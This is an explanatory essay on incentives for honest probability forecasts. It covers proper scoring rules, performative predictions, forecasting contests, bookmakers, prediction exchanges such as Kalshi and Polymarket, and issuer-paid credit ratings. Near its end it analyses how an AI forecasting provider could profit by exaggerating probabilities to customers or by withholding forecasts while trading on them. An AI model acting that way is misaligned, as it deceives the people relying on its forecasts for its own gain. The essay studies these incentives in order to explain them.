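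The result holds only if the owner announces the rule first, the agent faces a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, and the owner knows how much the agent values permission relative to accuracy. If permission is really worth 0.0225, a bar of 0.9 lets through every agent with a belief above 0.75 instead of 0.8. The value of permission must also be below (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Above that, even requiring a report of certainty would not deter an agent with a belief just under 0.8, so the owner has to approve only a random share of the agents that report certainty. If permission is worth 0.08, approving half of them restores the cut-off at 0.8 but also turns away half of the good requests. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because an agent that falsely claims certainty can lose an unlimited amount.

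The owner does not need to know how common each belief is or use a single cutoff for approval. The chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.85 to one at 0.9 and still give the right decisions. A slower rise would cause mistakes, though they would be small if the rise were only slightly slower.

Inflated reports are harmless if the owner uses them only to approve or refuse, but they mislead anyone else who takes them at face value. If the agent believed the chance of no frost was 82% but reported 90%, an insurer that relied on the report would charge too little for cover that night.

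### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it describes, in which case researchers call it performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

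A frost forecast affects whether an orchard's blossom freezes, because the owner acts on it, but it does not affect the temperature at a weather station outside the orchard. Suppose the owner scores the service on frost damage, on a night when an unprotected crop has a 90% chance of damage. If the service reports more than 20%, the owner protects the crop and there is no damage. If it reports 20% or less, the owner leaves the crop unprotected and the chance of damage is 90%. Every possible report is therefore wrong, and the service gets its best score by reporting just over 20%. It will do the same on every other dangerous night, so the owner cannot tell from its reports which of those nights are more dangerous.

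The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each action the owner might take. The service would report a 90% chance of damage without protection and 0% with it. Both numbers can be correct, as long as the forecast affects the damage only through the owner's decision.

But the owner sees the result of only one choice, which gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a user chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher stated chance of success. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. An honest forecaster sends the user to the first and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster that reports only 20% for the first sends the user to the second, so nobody tests the false 20%. This forecaster expects a penalty of only about 0.19, because the second action succeeds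 less often but its result is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this problem in general, but they describe payments that can. One gives the forecaster a share of the user's result, so steering the user to a worse action lowers the forecaster's pay. This rewards good decisions but not exact probabilities, because any report that leads to the same decision earns the same amount. Adding a Brier payment for the action taken fixes this, provided that payment is too small to make a worse decision profitable.

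Another solution is to use repeated cases to estimate how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones, and to charge the forecaster only for that gap. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering users towards outcomes that are easy to predict. This method needs at least two observed cases of each action taken, so one frost night is not enough.

### Money and effort

When only the score affects the provider's payoff, the provider does best by reporting the probability it believes, even if b is tiny. But the incentive can be very weak. At b = $100, a provider that reports 10% when it believes 30% expects to lose only $4 more than an honest one, while the owner loses $1,000 on average. To raise the provider's extra expected loss to $1,000, b would have to be $25,000.

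At that level an honest 10% forecast followed by frost costs the service $20,250, about twice the owner's loss. Suppose the service can pay at most $10,000 before it goes bankrupt. Any report below about 37% then costs it the same $10,000 if frost comes, and of those reports, 0% costs it the least if frost doesn't. The payment limit makes the rule improper, because the service's best report is now 0% whenever it thinks frost is less likely than not, and 100% whenever it thinks frost is more likely.

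The owner could avoid this by paying the service $25,000 before each night and deducting the penalty afterwards. But on a night with a 10% chance of frost, an honest service would keep $22,750 on average, more than twice what a frost would cost. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty has no upper limit, although limiting reports to between 1% and 99% keeps it under 4.61 times b.

Good forecasts also take work. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with an expert who learns about a coin by flipping it, at a cost. All proper scoring rules reward the expert for honestly reporting what the flips suggest, but some make more flips worthwhile than others.

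In the frost example described earlier, the accurate service saves the owner $50,000 over 200 nights compared with the one that forecasts 15% every night. Its Brier score is better by only 0.0075, which at b = $100 adds only $150 to the provider's pay over the whole period. If telling the nights apart requires $10,000 of sensors, the provider will make more money by not buying them and honestly reporting 15% every night. Buying the sensors pays off for the provider only if b is above about $6,700, or if the provider receives at least a fifth of what the owner saves.

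### Contests and reputations

A customer may hire whichever forecaster has done best. Suppose ten services all believe that the chance of frost is 30%, and the owner will give next season's contract to the one with the best Brier score tonight. If all of them report 30%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the contract. If one reports 29% and the rest report 30%, it will win if there is no frost, which it believes has a 70% chance. The service gains by misreporting its belief, even though the Brier score is proper, because the prize is not proportional to the score.

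*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that prizes for the top few can favour surprising forecasts, because when the likely outcome happens, everyone else has predicted it too. The distortion is greater when there are fewer questions. Such prizes can also distort the forecasts of whoever is leading. MacKay was ahead near the end of a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. His new probabilities turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

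According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), organisers still like such contests because one large prize attracts more interest than many small payments and costs less to administer. The winner of a 2017 sports-forecasting competition on Kaggle, a data science website, modelled the other competitors' entries as well as the games.

Reputation can push forecasts the other way. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares the two incentives for forecasts of a single number, such as tonight's lowest temperature. Each forecaster has both public and private information. Suppose public information points to 2°C, a service's own sensors point to −2°C, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then 0°C, halfway between them.

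In a contest with many entrants, where only the closest forecast wins, the service will forecast about −0.5°C, putting 62% of the weight on its own sensors instead of 50%. Moving slightly away from its best estimate hardly reduces its chance of being right, but it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with.

A service that wants to look well informed, and whose customers assume it is honest, will forecast 1°C even though its best estimate is 0°C. Customers infer its sensor reading from the forecast and judge the service by how close that reading was to the actual temperature. Because the service expects 0°C, it wants them to believe its sensors indicated 0°C, and an honest service with that reading would have forecast 1°C. The weight its forecast gives to its own sensors falls to 25%.

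Customers who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value, and the service can then no longer convey everything it knows. In one equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the service says only "high" or "low". The incentive to move forecasts towards public opinion also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Those who do know may exaggerate to prove their ability. Honest forecasts become the service's best choice again if customers commit in advance to judging it only by the size of its errors.

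Evidence from economic forecasting suggests that the urge to stand out is often stronger. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey on the American economy, gave too little weight to public information and too much to their own. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which were published only five years later, showed no such bias. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce) found signs that independent economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions did, which would fit a greater need for publicity.

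Exaggeration can make the average of many forecasts more accurate, because private errors tend to cancel out while the private information remains. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that exaggeration raised the precision of the survey average by 30 to 100%. An orchard owner who buys a single exaggerated forecast has no others to average it with.

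## Bookmakers stake money and exchanges charge fees

Bookmakers and betting exchanges both publish odds, which are probabilities in another form. A bookmaker sets the odds and pays winning customers out of its own funds, so it can lose money if the odds are wrong. An exchange matches customers who want to bet against each other and takes a fee whichever of them wins.

### From odds to probabilities

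Decimal odds are the amount a winning bettor gets back for each dollar staked, including the stake. At odds of 1.90, a winning $100 bet returns $190. To break even, the bettor has to win 1/1.90 of the time, or 52.6%.

If a bookmaker offers 1.90 on both sides of a contest, the implied probabilities add up to 105.3%. Bookmakers call this total the overround. If customers stake $100 on each side, the bookmaker takes in $200, pays out $190 and keeps $10, or 5%. The usual way to recover the probabilities is to divide each implied probability by the total, which here gives 50% for each side.

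Dividing by the total is accurate only if the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome. *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) models a bookmaker without competitors whose customers disagree about the chances but are right on average. If the favourite has an 80% chance, fair odds are 1.25 on the favourite and 5 on the outsider. In the model, the bookmaker earns the most by offering about 1.18 and 4.08, which are 6% and 18% worse than fair, because poor odds put off fewer of the people who like outsiders. Dividing by the total then gives the outsider a 22.4% chance instead of 20%. Bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per dollar under such odds, a pattern economists call favourite–longshot bias.

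### What a stake rewards

A bookmaker that takes bets on frost at a weather station near the orchard might offer odds of 9.50, which imply a chance of about 10.5%, on a night when the true chance is 30%. The owner could stake $1,053 and get back $10,000 if frost came, enough to replace the lost crop. The bookmaker would take in $1,053 and expect to pay out $3,000, so its error would cost it almost $2,000, while a frost service that made the same error would lose nothing.

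According to a popular account, bookmakers don't need to know the probabilities, because they set odds that attract equal money to each side and make their money from the commission. Levitt (2002) tested this on American football in *How Do Markets Function?*, a working paper that the *Economic Journal* published in revised form in 2004. In the standard bet, the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in points, called the spread, which makes each side roughly an even chance. The bettor risks $110 to win $100 and so needs to win 52.4% of the time to break even.

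Levitt obtained data on 19,770 bets that 285 entrants placed on 242 games in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 season. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the bets were on one side, and in nearly 10% of games, more than 80% were.

An unbalanced book can be more profitable than a balanced one. Let f be the share of the money on the favourite, p the chance that the favourite beats the spread, and v the commission on losing bets, which is 10%. For each dollar that a bettor stands to win, the bookmaker's expected profit is:

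(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

If either f or p is 50%, this comes to v/2, or 5%. A bookmaker can earn this commission by understanding its customers well enough to balance the money, or by understanding football well enough to give each side an even chance of beating the spread. If it understands both, it can earn more by setting spreads that draw most of the money to the side more likely to lose. If 63% of the money goes on favourites that beat the spread 48% of the time, the profit is 6.1%. But if the bookmaker has misjudged the teams and those favourites beat the spread more than about 59% of the time, it loses money.

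The bookmaker in Levitt's data seems to have used both kinds of knowledge. When the visiting team was the favourite, it attracted 68% of the bets, but only 47.8% of those bets won. Levitt estimated that bettors would win 49.45% of their bets overall, which raises the bookmaker's gross profit from 5.0% to 6.16%. The extra risk was small because good and bad results largely cancel over about 250 games. In his example, a bookmaker would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

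The contest data have several weaknesses. Entrants paid $250 and competed for prizes based on their total number of correct picks, so they had no money on any single game. The winner took 60% of the pool, which gave entrants a reason to pick teams that others would avoid. Every pick counted equally, so the data don't show how confident people were. Only 100 of the 285 entered every week, and the entrants may not have resembled ordinary bettors. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach later examined real basketball bets at four bookmakers and also found that favourites attracted a disproportionate share. That supports Levitt's finding of an imbalance, but not his estimate of the profit.

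A stake rewards a provider for knowing the probability but not for publishing it. The spread implied that each side had an even chance, and the bookmaker profited because the actual chance was about 48%. Under a proper scoring rule, the same misstatement would have cost the bookmaker money.

Customers can bet on either side, which limits the distortion. Once a team's chance of beating the spread passes 52.4%, anyone can make money by betting on it. Bookmakers went slightly beyond this limit. Over 21 seasons and almost 5,000 games, visiting favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time, so a person who always bet against them would have made about $1.90 for every $110 staked.

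### Reserves and unwelcome customers

*Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) examines the risks that bookmakers take, using the records of six illegal operations in and around New York. The Brooklyn district attorney had seized most of these records in the 1990s. The largest operation took about $500,000 in bets a day and often won or lost $100,000. Strumpf calculated that it needed a reserve of about $750,000 to stay solvent, against an expected profit of about $1 million a year. It could have passed on much of this risk cheaply but chose not to. All of these bookmakers had been arrested, so they may have been more reckless or less competent than most.

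The reserve matters because a stake gives a forecaster reason to be careful only up to the amount the forecaster can pay. Even with money at stake, the larger operations distorted their prices, using customers' betting histories to charge some of them more. Loyal fans of the New York Yankees paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet.

Bookmakers can also turn away customers who know more than they do. Hegarty and Whelan report that the retail bookmakers who dominate European soccer betting limit or ban customers who seem to be looking for the best odds. A bookmaker that does this loses less when its price is wrong. If the frost bookmaker accepts at most $5 from any grower with a good thermometer, it can leave its odds at 9.50 all night and lose almost nothing.

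The soccer odds suggest that this affects accuracy. In data on more than 80,000 matches, Hegarty and Whelan found a substantial longshot bias in ordinary bets on a home win, away win or draw. They found none in handicap bets on the same matches, where bookmakers accept large bets from professionals and compete on price. Handicap bets include few extreme longshots, but the difference remained over the range of probabilities that both markets covered.

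### How an exchange earns its money

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) explains how Betfair, the largest betting exchange, handled a bet on a match between Germany and Italy. One customer staked £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3, and another put up the £3.30 that the first stood to win. Betfair held the £4.30 until the match ended, then gave it to the winner, less a commission that is typically 2% of the winnings. Betfair couldn't lose money on the bet, because it earned 6.6p if Italy won and 2p if not.

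Kalshi, an American exchange, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In a filing with the US futures regulator, Kalshi gave its general trading fee, rounded up to the next cent, as:

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. A trader who buys 100 frost contracts at 30 cents pays a $1.47 fee, regardless of whether there is frost or whether 30% was a good estimate. The fee per contract is highest at 50 cents. The P(1 − P) term in the fee is also the average Brier score of a calibrated forecast of P, so the exchange earns most per contract on the questions where prices are least informative.

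The table compares the cost of betting on an even chance.

| Type of bet | Charge | Win rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker, odds of 1.90 | Included in the odds | 52.6% |
| Bookmaker, $110 to win $100 | Included in the odds | 52.4% |
| Kalshi, contract at 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 51.8% |
| Betfair, odds of 2.00 | 2% of winnings | 50.5% |

A lower charge lets bettors profit from smaller pricing errors, so wrong prices are less likely to last. With odds of 1.90 on both sides, the true probability can be anywhere from 47.4% to 52.6% without giving anyone a profitable bet. On Betfair, the range is about 49.5% to 50.5%.

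### Why an exchange's prices can be accurate

The exchange doesn't need to know anything about football or frost, because its traders have money at stake. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of frost costs 10 cents, a trader who thinks the chance of frost is 30% expects to gain about 20 cents on each one. Buying contracts pushes the price up, and the trader has a reason to keep buying until the price approaches 30 cents or the money runs out.

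Whelan compared Betfair's last prices before kick-off with the results of 200,622 soccer matches from 2022 to 2024 and detected no bias. He explains this with a model in which people disagree about a team's chances but are right on average. In the model, customers with the strongest opinions accept the available odds, while others post odds that are better for themselves and wait for a taker. In Whelan's data, those who accepted offers just before kick-off lost 2.5% of their stakes on average, and those who posted them gained 0.6%, after commission.

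Less informed traders therefore pay for much of the accuracy. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly ended in "no". Market makers, the firms and individuals who continually offer to buy and sell, profited enough from these traders' losses to cover their own losses to better-informed traders. According to *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026), investigators for New York City Council reported in November 2026 that individual accounts had much heavier net losses than institutional accounts, and that young people had much heavier net losses than older people.

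A price reflects how much money people bet as well as what they believe. Manski showed in 2006 that the price can be far from the traders' average belief. Suppose 30% of traders think the chance of frost is 35%, the other 70% think it is 5%, and everyone bets the same amount. The average belief is 14%. At 14 cents, the first group's money would buy many more contracts than the second group could match, and the two sides balance only at 30 cents. An owner who mistook the price for the average belief would protect the crop, even though a 14% chance of frost would not justify it.

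### Thin markets and the cost of a subsidy

These arguments hold only if people are willing to trade. A market on frost in one valley might attract only a few growers. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that the median Kalshi market up to the end of 2025 had only 47 trades. Thin trading is expensive for those who take part. In Whelan's data, customers who accepted offers lost more in matches with wide gaps between the odds for and against an outcome.

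The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule deals with this by adding an automated trader that will always quote a price. A sponsor who wants the forecast pays for it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which uses the rule, gives the price of outcome i as:

exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

Here qᵢ is the number of contracts that traders have bought on that outcome, and b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trade costs the change in b × ln Σ exp(qⱼ/b).

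A trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from p to r gains b × ln(r/p). This is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score, so someone who trades once does best by moving the price to the probability they believe. With b = $100, a trader who moves the chance of frost from 50% to 30% gains $33.65 if there is no frost and loses $51.08 if there is. If 30% is the correct probability, the trader gains $8.23 on average.

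*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several people trade in turn, their total profit depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome. That profit is the sponsor's loss. If n outcomes start at equal prices, the winning outcome starts at 1/n and can't rise above 1, so the sponsor can never lose more than b × ln n. For two outcomes and b = $100, the limit is $69.31. Unequal starting prices raise the limit. If the market starts at the orchard's 15% base rate, a frost could cost the sponsor up to $189.71.

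The sponsor can therefore buy information at a known maximum price, but a small subsidy won't buy much. The accurate frost service saved the owner $50,000 over 200 nights compared with a constant 15% forecast. With b = $100, a single trader with the same knowledge who moved the price each night from 15% to either 10% or 30% would expect to earn only about $520 over the whole period. If that knowledge required $10,000 of sensors, b would have to be about $1,900 to make them worth buying, and the sponsor could then lose as much as $3,600 in one night.

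### Longshots, manipulation and disputed results

Active markets can also misprice unlikely events. The errors on Betfair appear late in matches. Whelan found that customers who accepted offers on the least likely tenth of outcomes around the 87th minute lost about 70% of their stakes, possibly because people watching a match overestimate the chance of a late comeback.

The longshot bias appears across many subjects on Kalshi. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it in data on more than 300,000 contracts, although prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached closing. The evidence from Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades there and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, but the margin of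 error included zero. Giving every contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6.3 cents, and grouping related contracts and giving every event equal weight turned it into a profit of 4.1 cents.

Traders can also profit by changing the outcome. Anyone holding enough frost contracts could put a heater or a block of ice next to the thermometer. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) looks for similar manipulation in Polymarket contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over five minutes. It identifies cases where unusually heavy trading on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed the price one way in the last minute. When the push favoured a side that Polymarket had given a 30–40% chance, that side won 52% of the time, compared with 32% normally. There were only 65 such pushes, and some may have been ordinary trading.

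Disputes over the result add another error. If traders think an exchange has a 5% chance of ruling wrongly on whether there was a frost, a contract on a 30% chance of frost is worth 32 cents, and one on a certain frost is worth only 95 cents. The exchange still collects its trading fee when its ruling is wrong.

### Kalshi and Polymarket in 2026

Combined trading volume on the two exchanges rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reported that total for a single week in September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. But *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with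 partners to make a market seem busier.

Fees vary by subject on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. According to River Markets' guide to Kalshi's fees, customers who accept an offer pay the 7% rate in the formula, and those who post one pay about a quarter as much. River Markets' *Polymarket US fees and offerings* lists rates of 4–7% for accepting an offer on Polymarket's American exchange since July 2026, with no fee on geopolitics markets. Posting an offer there is free.

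The next table shows what people trade, using Le's figures for Kalshi and those of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe for Polymarket.

| Subject | Kalshi: share of contracts, 2021–2025 | Polymarket: share of money spent, November 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 76% | 37% |
| Politics | 13% | 28% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4% | 25% |
| Finance | 4% | 3% |
| Weather | 2% | 1% |

Trading volume depends on what people enjoy betting on, which may have little to do with which forecasts are useful. An exchange that earns its money from fees has much more to gain from another big match than from a reliable frost market. The World Cup final drew about $1.9 billion on Kalshi alone, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*. All the 2026 midterm elections together drew $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Radde's *How the 2026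 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

Calibration also differs by subject. Le analysed 353 million trades on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025. Political prices were too close to 50% on both. On Kalshi, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics but 69% in weather. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days before a result and too close to 50% earlier than that.

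These errors could mislead the orchard owner. Le measured how far prices had to be stretched or shrunk to match the outcomes. For a weather contract priced at 15 cents three to six hours before the result, his correction gives a probability of about 22%, ignoring any general tilt towards "yes" or "no". An owner who read the price as a 15% probability would leave the crop unprotected, even though 22% is above the 20% threshold for protecting it. Le's weather contracts covered many kinds of event, so a frost market might need a different correction.

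Regulators have mostly been concerned with gambling licences and marketing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, supervises Kalshi, and Polymarket reopened to Americans through a regulated exchange in December 2025. The Block reports that more than a dozen state regulators have accused the two companies of running unlicensed gambling businesses. New York City Council will hold a hearing on 14 December 2026 on a proposed law about how prediction markets advertise. Neither the accusations nor the proposed law would make either company responsible for badly calibrated prices.

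Automated programs already place a large share of the bets on Betfair, and language models have begun to trade too. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trade real money on live prediction markets. This tests both how well they forecast and how well they manage bets, which are different skills. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested a language model in replays of real markets. The model bet aggressively and lost heavily, while a simple price-following rule made a profit.

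AI traders may also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of a small 2024 model were given $100 each and traded on 50 questions. They tended to be right or wrong together. If most people in a market consult the same AI system, the market could reflect little more than one opinion, even with heavy trading.

### Whether an AI provider is more like a bookmaker or an exchange

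An AI provider sets probabilities itself, as a bookmaker does, but it usually earns its money as an exchange does, by charging fees, either for a subscription or for use. A frost service that charges $1 a forecast earns $200 over 200 nights, whether it distinguishes the dangerous nights or gives a 15% chance of frost every night.

A chatbot's private forecast lacks the main protection that each betting business has. A bookmaker loses money if its odds are badly wrong and it accepts bets from people who know better. An exchange loses nothing when a price is wrong, but its traders can profit by correcting it. When a chatbot tells one orchard owner that the chance of frost is 10%, the provider has no money at risk, and nobody else sees the number or can bet against it.

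Turning the provider into a bookmaker would give it a reason both to learn the true chance and to misstate it. Suppose the chance of frost tonight is 10%, so a promise of $10,000 if frost comes is worth $1,000. An owner who trusts the provider and hears "19%" would pay up to $1,900 for it. If the provider also had to accept bets against frost at 19%, from anyone and in large amounts, a better-informed rival could place those bets and make the exaggeration cost the provider money. A provider free to turn such rivals away would keep most of the profit.

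The provider could instead trade on an exchange, where it would profit from being right before others were. But it would then earn more by withholding its forecast for a while. If frost contracts cost 10 cents and the provider believes the chance is 30%, it should buy as many as it can before telling anyone. The owner may then hear the forecast too late to light the heaters.

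## Credit rating agencies and the question of who pays

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay a debt. Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, and investors use ratings to decide which bonds to buy and at what price. A rating agency makes forecasts, as a bookmaker does, but earns fees, as an exchange does. If the issuer of a highly rated bond fails to pay what it owes, the investors lose money and the agency keeps its fee.

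### A forecast without a probability

S&P, one of the three largest agencies with Moody's and Fitch, grades bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds already in default. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and BB+ and below are speculative grade. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks an A bond as safer than a BBB bond but gives no probability of default for either. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) explains that the agencies' main aim is to rank borrowers correctly on a given date. They do not intend a grade to mean the same default risk over time, so in a recession every borrower can become riskier while the grades stay the same.

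Suppose the frost service gave letters instead of percentages, with an A for the 150 nights with a 10% chance of frost and a B for the 50 nights with a 30% chance. An owner who knew what the letters stood for would save the same $50,000 as with the accurate service. But an owner who knew only that B was riskier than A could not compare either letter with the 20% threshold. If 60% of the B nights froze the following spring, the service could still say it had ranked the nights correctly.

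The calibration of credit ratings is hard to enforce because the usual test compares the observed default frequency with a stated probability, and the agencies don't state one. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, considered checking ratings against estimated default probabilities but decided against it because nobody knows the correct probability for each grade. Even if the agencies stated one, checking a grade with a 0.5% chance of default to within half a percentage point would take about 1,320 bonds, and more in practice because defaults cluster in recessions.

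An investor can still use past records to calculate how often each grade defaulted. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund did this for Moody's ratings in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, published in the Review of Finance. The table gives the share of A-rated bonds that defaulted between 1980 and 2010. The accuracy ratio measures how well the full range of grades separated bonds that defaulted from those that didn't, and would be zero if the agency had assigned grades at random.

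| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal (sample only) | 0% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured finance bonds pay out from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. Those rated A defaulted at about 50 times the rate of corporate bonds rated A. Yet S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that the company had always had one consistent scale, and Moody's described its ratings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a common language for comparing risk across types of bond.

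### Why the borrower pays

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, an arrangement called investor-pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the change partly to the photocopier, which let investors copy a subscriber's reports without paying. Economists call this a free-rider problem. If the orchard owner's neighbours can get the frost forecast from a subscriber, each has a reason not to subscribe, and the service may not earn enough to pay for its sensors.

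When the issuer pays, the agency can publish its ratings for free, since the issuer wants as many investors as possible to see them. The weakness is that the issuer also wants a high rating. The agencies have long answered that their reputation is worth more to them than any one fee. deHaan points out that losing their reputation may do them little harm in the short run, because regulations and investment policies require ratings and there are few substitutes. The three largest agencies controlled 97% of the regulated American industry through 2013.

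An issuer can also get an inflated rating when every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each independently rate a bond one step too high half the time and one step too low the other half. If the issuer sees both ratings and pays to publish only the higher, the published rating is too high three times in four, and by half a step on average. With three agencies, it is too high seven times in eight. Issuers gain most from this practice, called rating shopping, when agencies are likely to disagree, which is why *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) links it to complex assets. Issuers of corporate bonds have less opportunity to do this, because several agencies rate most of those bonds anyway.

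Regulation can make matters worse, because some rules let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. These investors then value a high rating even if it is uninformative. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that decides how much to spend on learning about each bond. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency earns more by handing out high ratings than by paying for information. Similarly, if a bank lent only to farms with an A from a frost service, an orchard owner would pay for the A and might not care how the service arrived at it.

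### Whether issuer-pays inflated ratings

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 provides an unusually clean test of whether who pays affects ratings, because Moody's was already charging issuers and rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

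S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. In their summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees had influenced the ratings.

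But a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, and paying issuers might have told it more about their businesses. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, tested this by comparing how the ratings of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies changed when Moody's and S&P switched to charging issuers. The more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Relative to investor-paid agencies, the issuer-paid agencies also became better at predicting defaults after the switch, and predicted them earlier.

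The two findings are compatible because Jiang and colleagues measured the level of the ratings, while Bonsall measured how well they predicted what happened later. A frost service could likewise buy better sensors while starting to bias its forecasts to suit favoured customers. Bonsall's results suggest that the 1974 rise was not entirely rating inflation, though they don't show that every upgrade was deserved.

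The case against issuer-pays is stronger for later decades. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou studied Moody's after it sold shares to the public in 2000, which put it under more pressure to raise revenue. Its ratings of corporate bonds and structured finance became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, and the gap was wider for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that these higher ratings were more informative.

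Structured finance produced the worst failures. The agencies earned record revenues in the mid-2000s from rating mortgage-backed securities and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), bonds backed by pools of other debts. According to deHaan, they downgraded 90% of the CDOs they had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, and 80% fell to speculative grade. Historically, far fewer than 1% of AAA ratings had fallen that far.

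Cornaggia and her co-authors argue that the rating errors favored the products that brought the agencies more revenue. In 2005 structured finance earned them 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds, and it received the most generous grades. The paper also gives evidence against the explanation that issuers shopped for high ratings while the agencies themselves were unbiased. Rating shopping works best for bonds that are hard to assess, but municipal and sovereign bonds are also hard to assess, and their ratings were not inflated. Inexperience probably contributed as well, since the agencies had rated companies for over a century but CDOs for only about ten years.

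### Investors have favourites too

Investors who own a bond gain from a high rating because it supports the bond's price, while those with a short position, a bet that the price will fall, gain from a low one. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, partly because it had falsely claimed not to know its subscribers' positions. The founder, who was also the main analyst, had received information about a client's position in at least three cases.

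*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, by Li, Peytcheva and Tang on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an experiment that tested whether knowing a client's financial interest affects analysts' ratings. Graduate business students acted as analysts and rated a safer and a riskier company using results from a standard credit model. Students who were told that an important client would profit if the company did well gave higher ratings than those told that the client would profit if it did badly. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice it. Students with no career at stake may behave differently from professional analysts, but the result shows that having investors pay for ratings does not by itself remove the conflict of interest.

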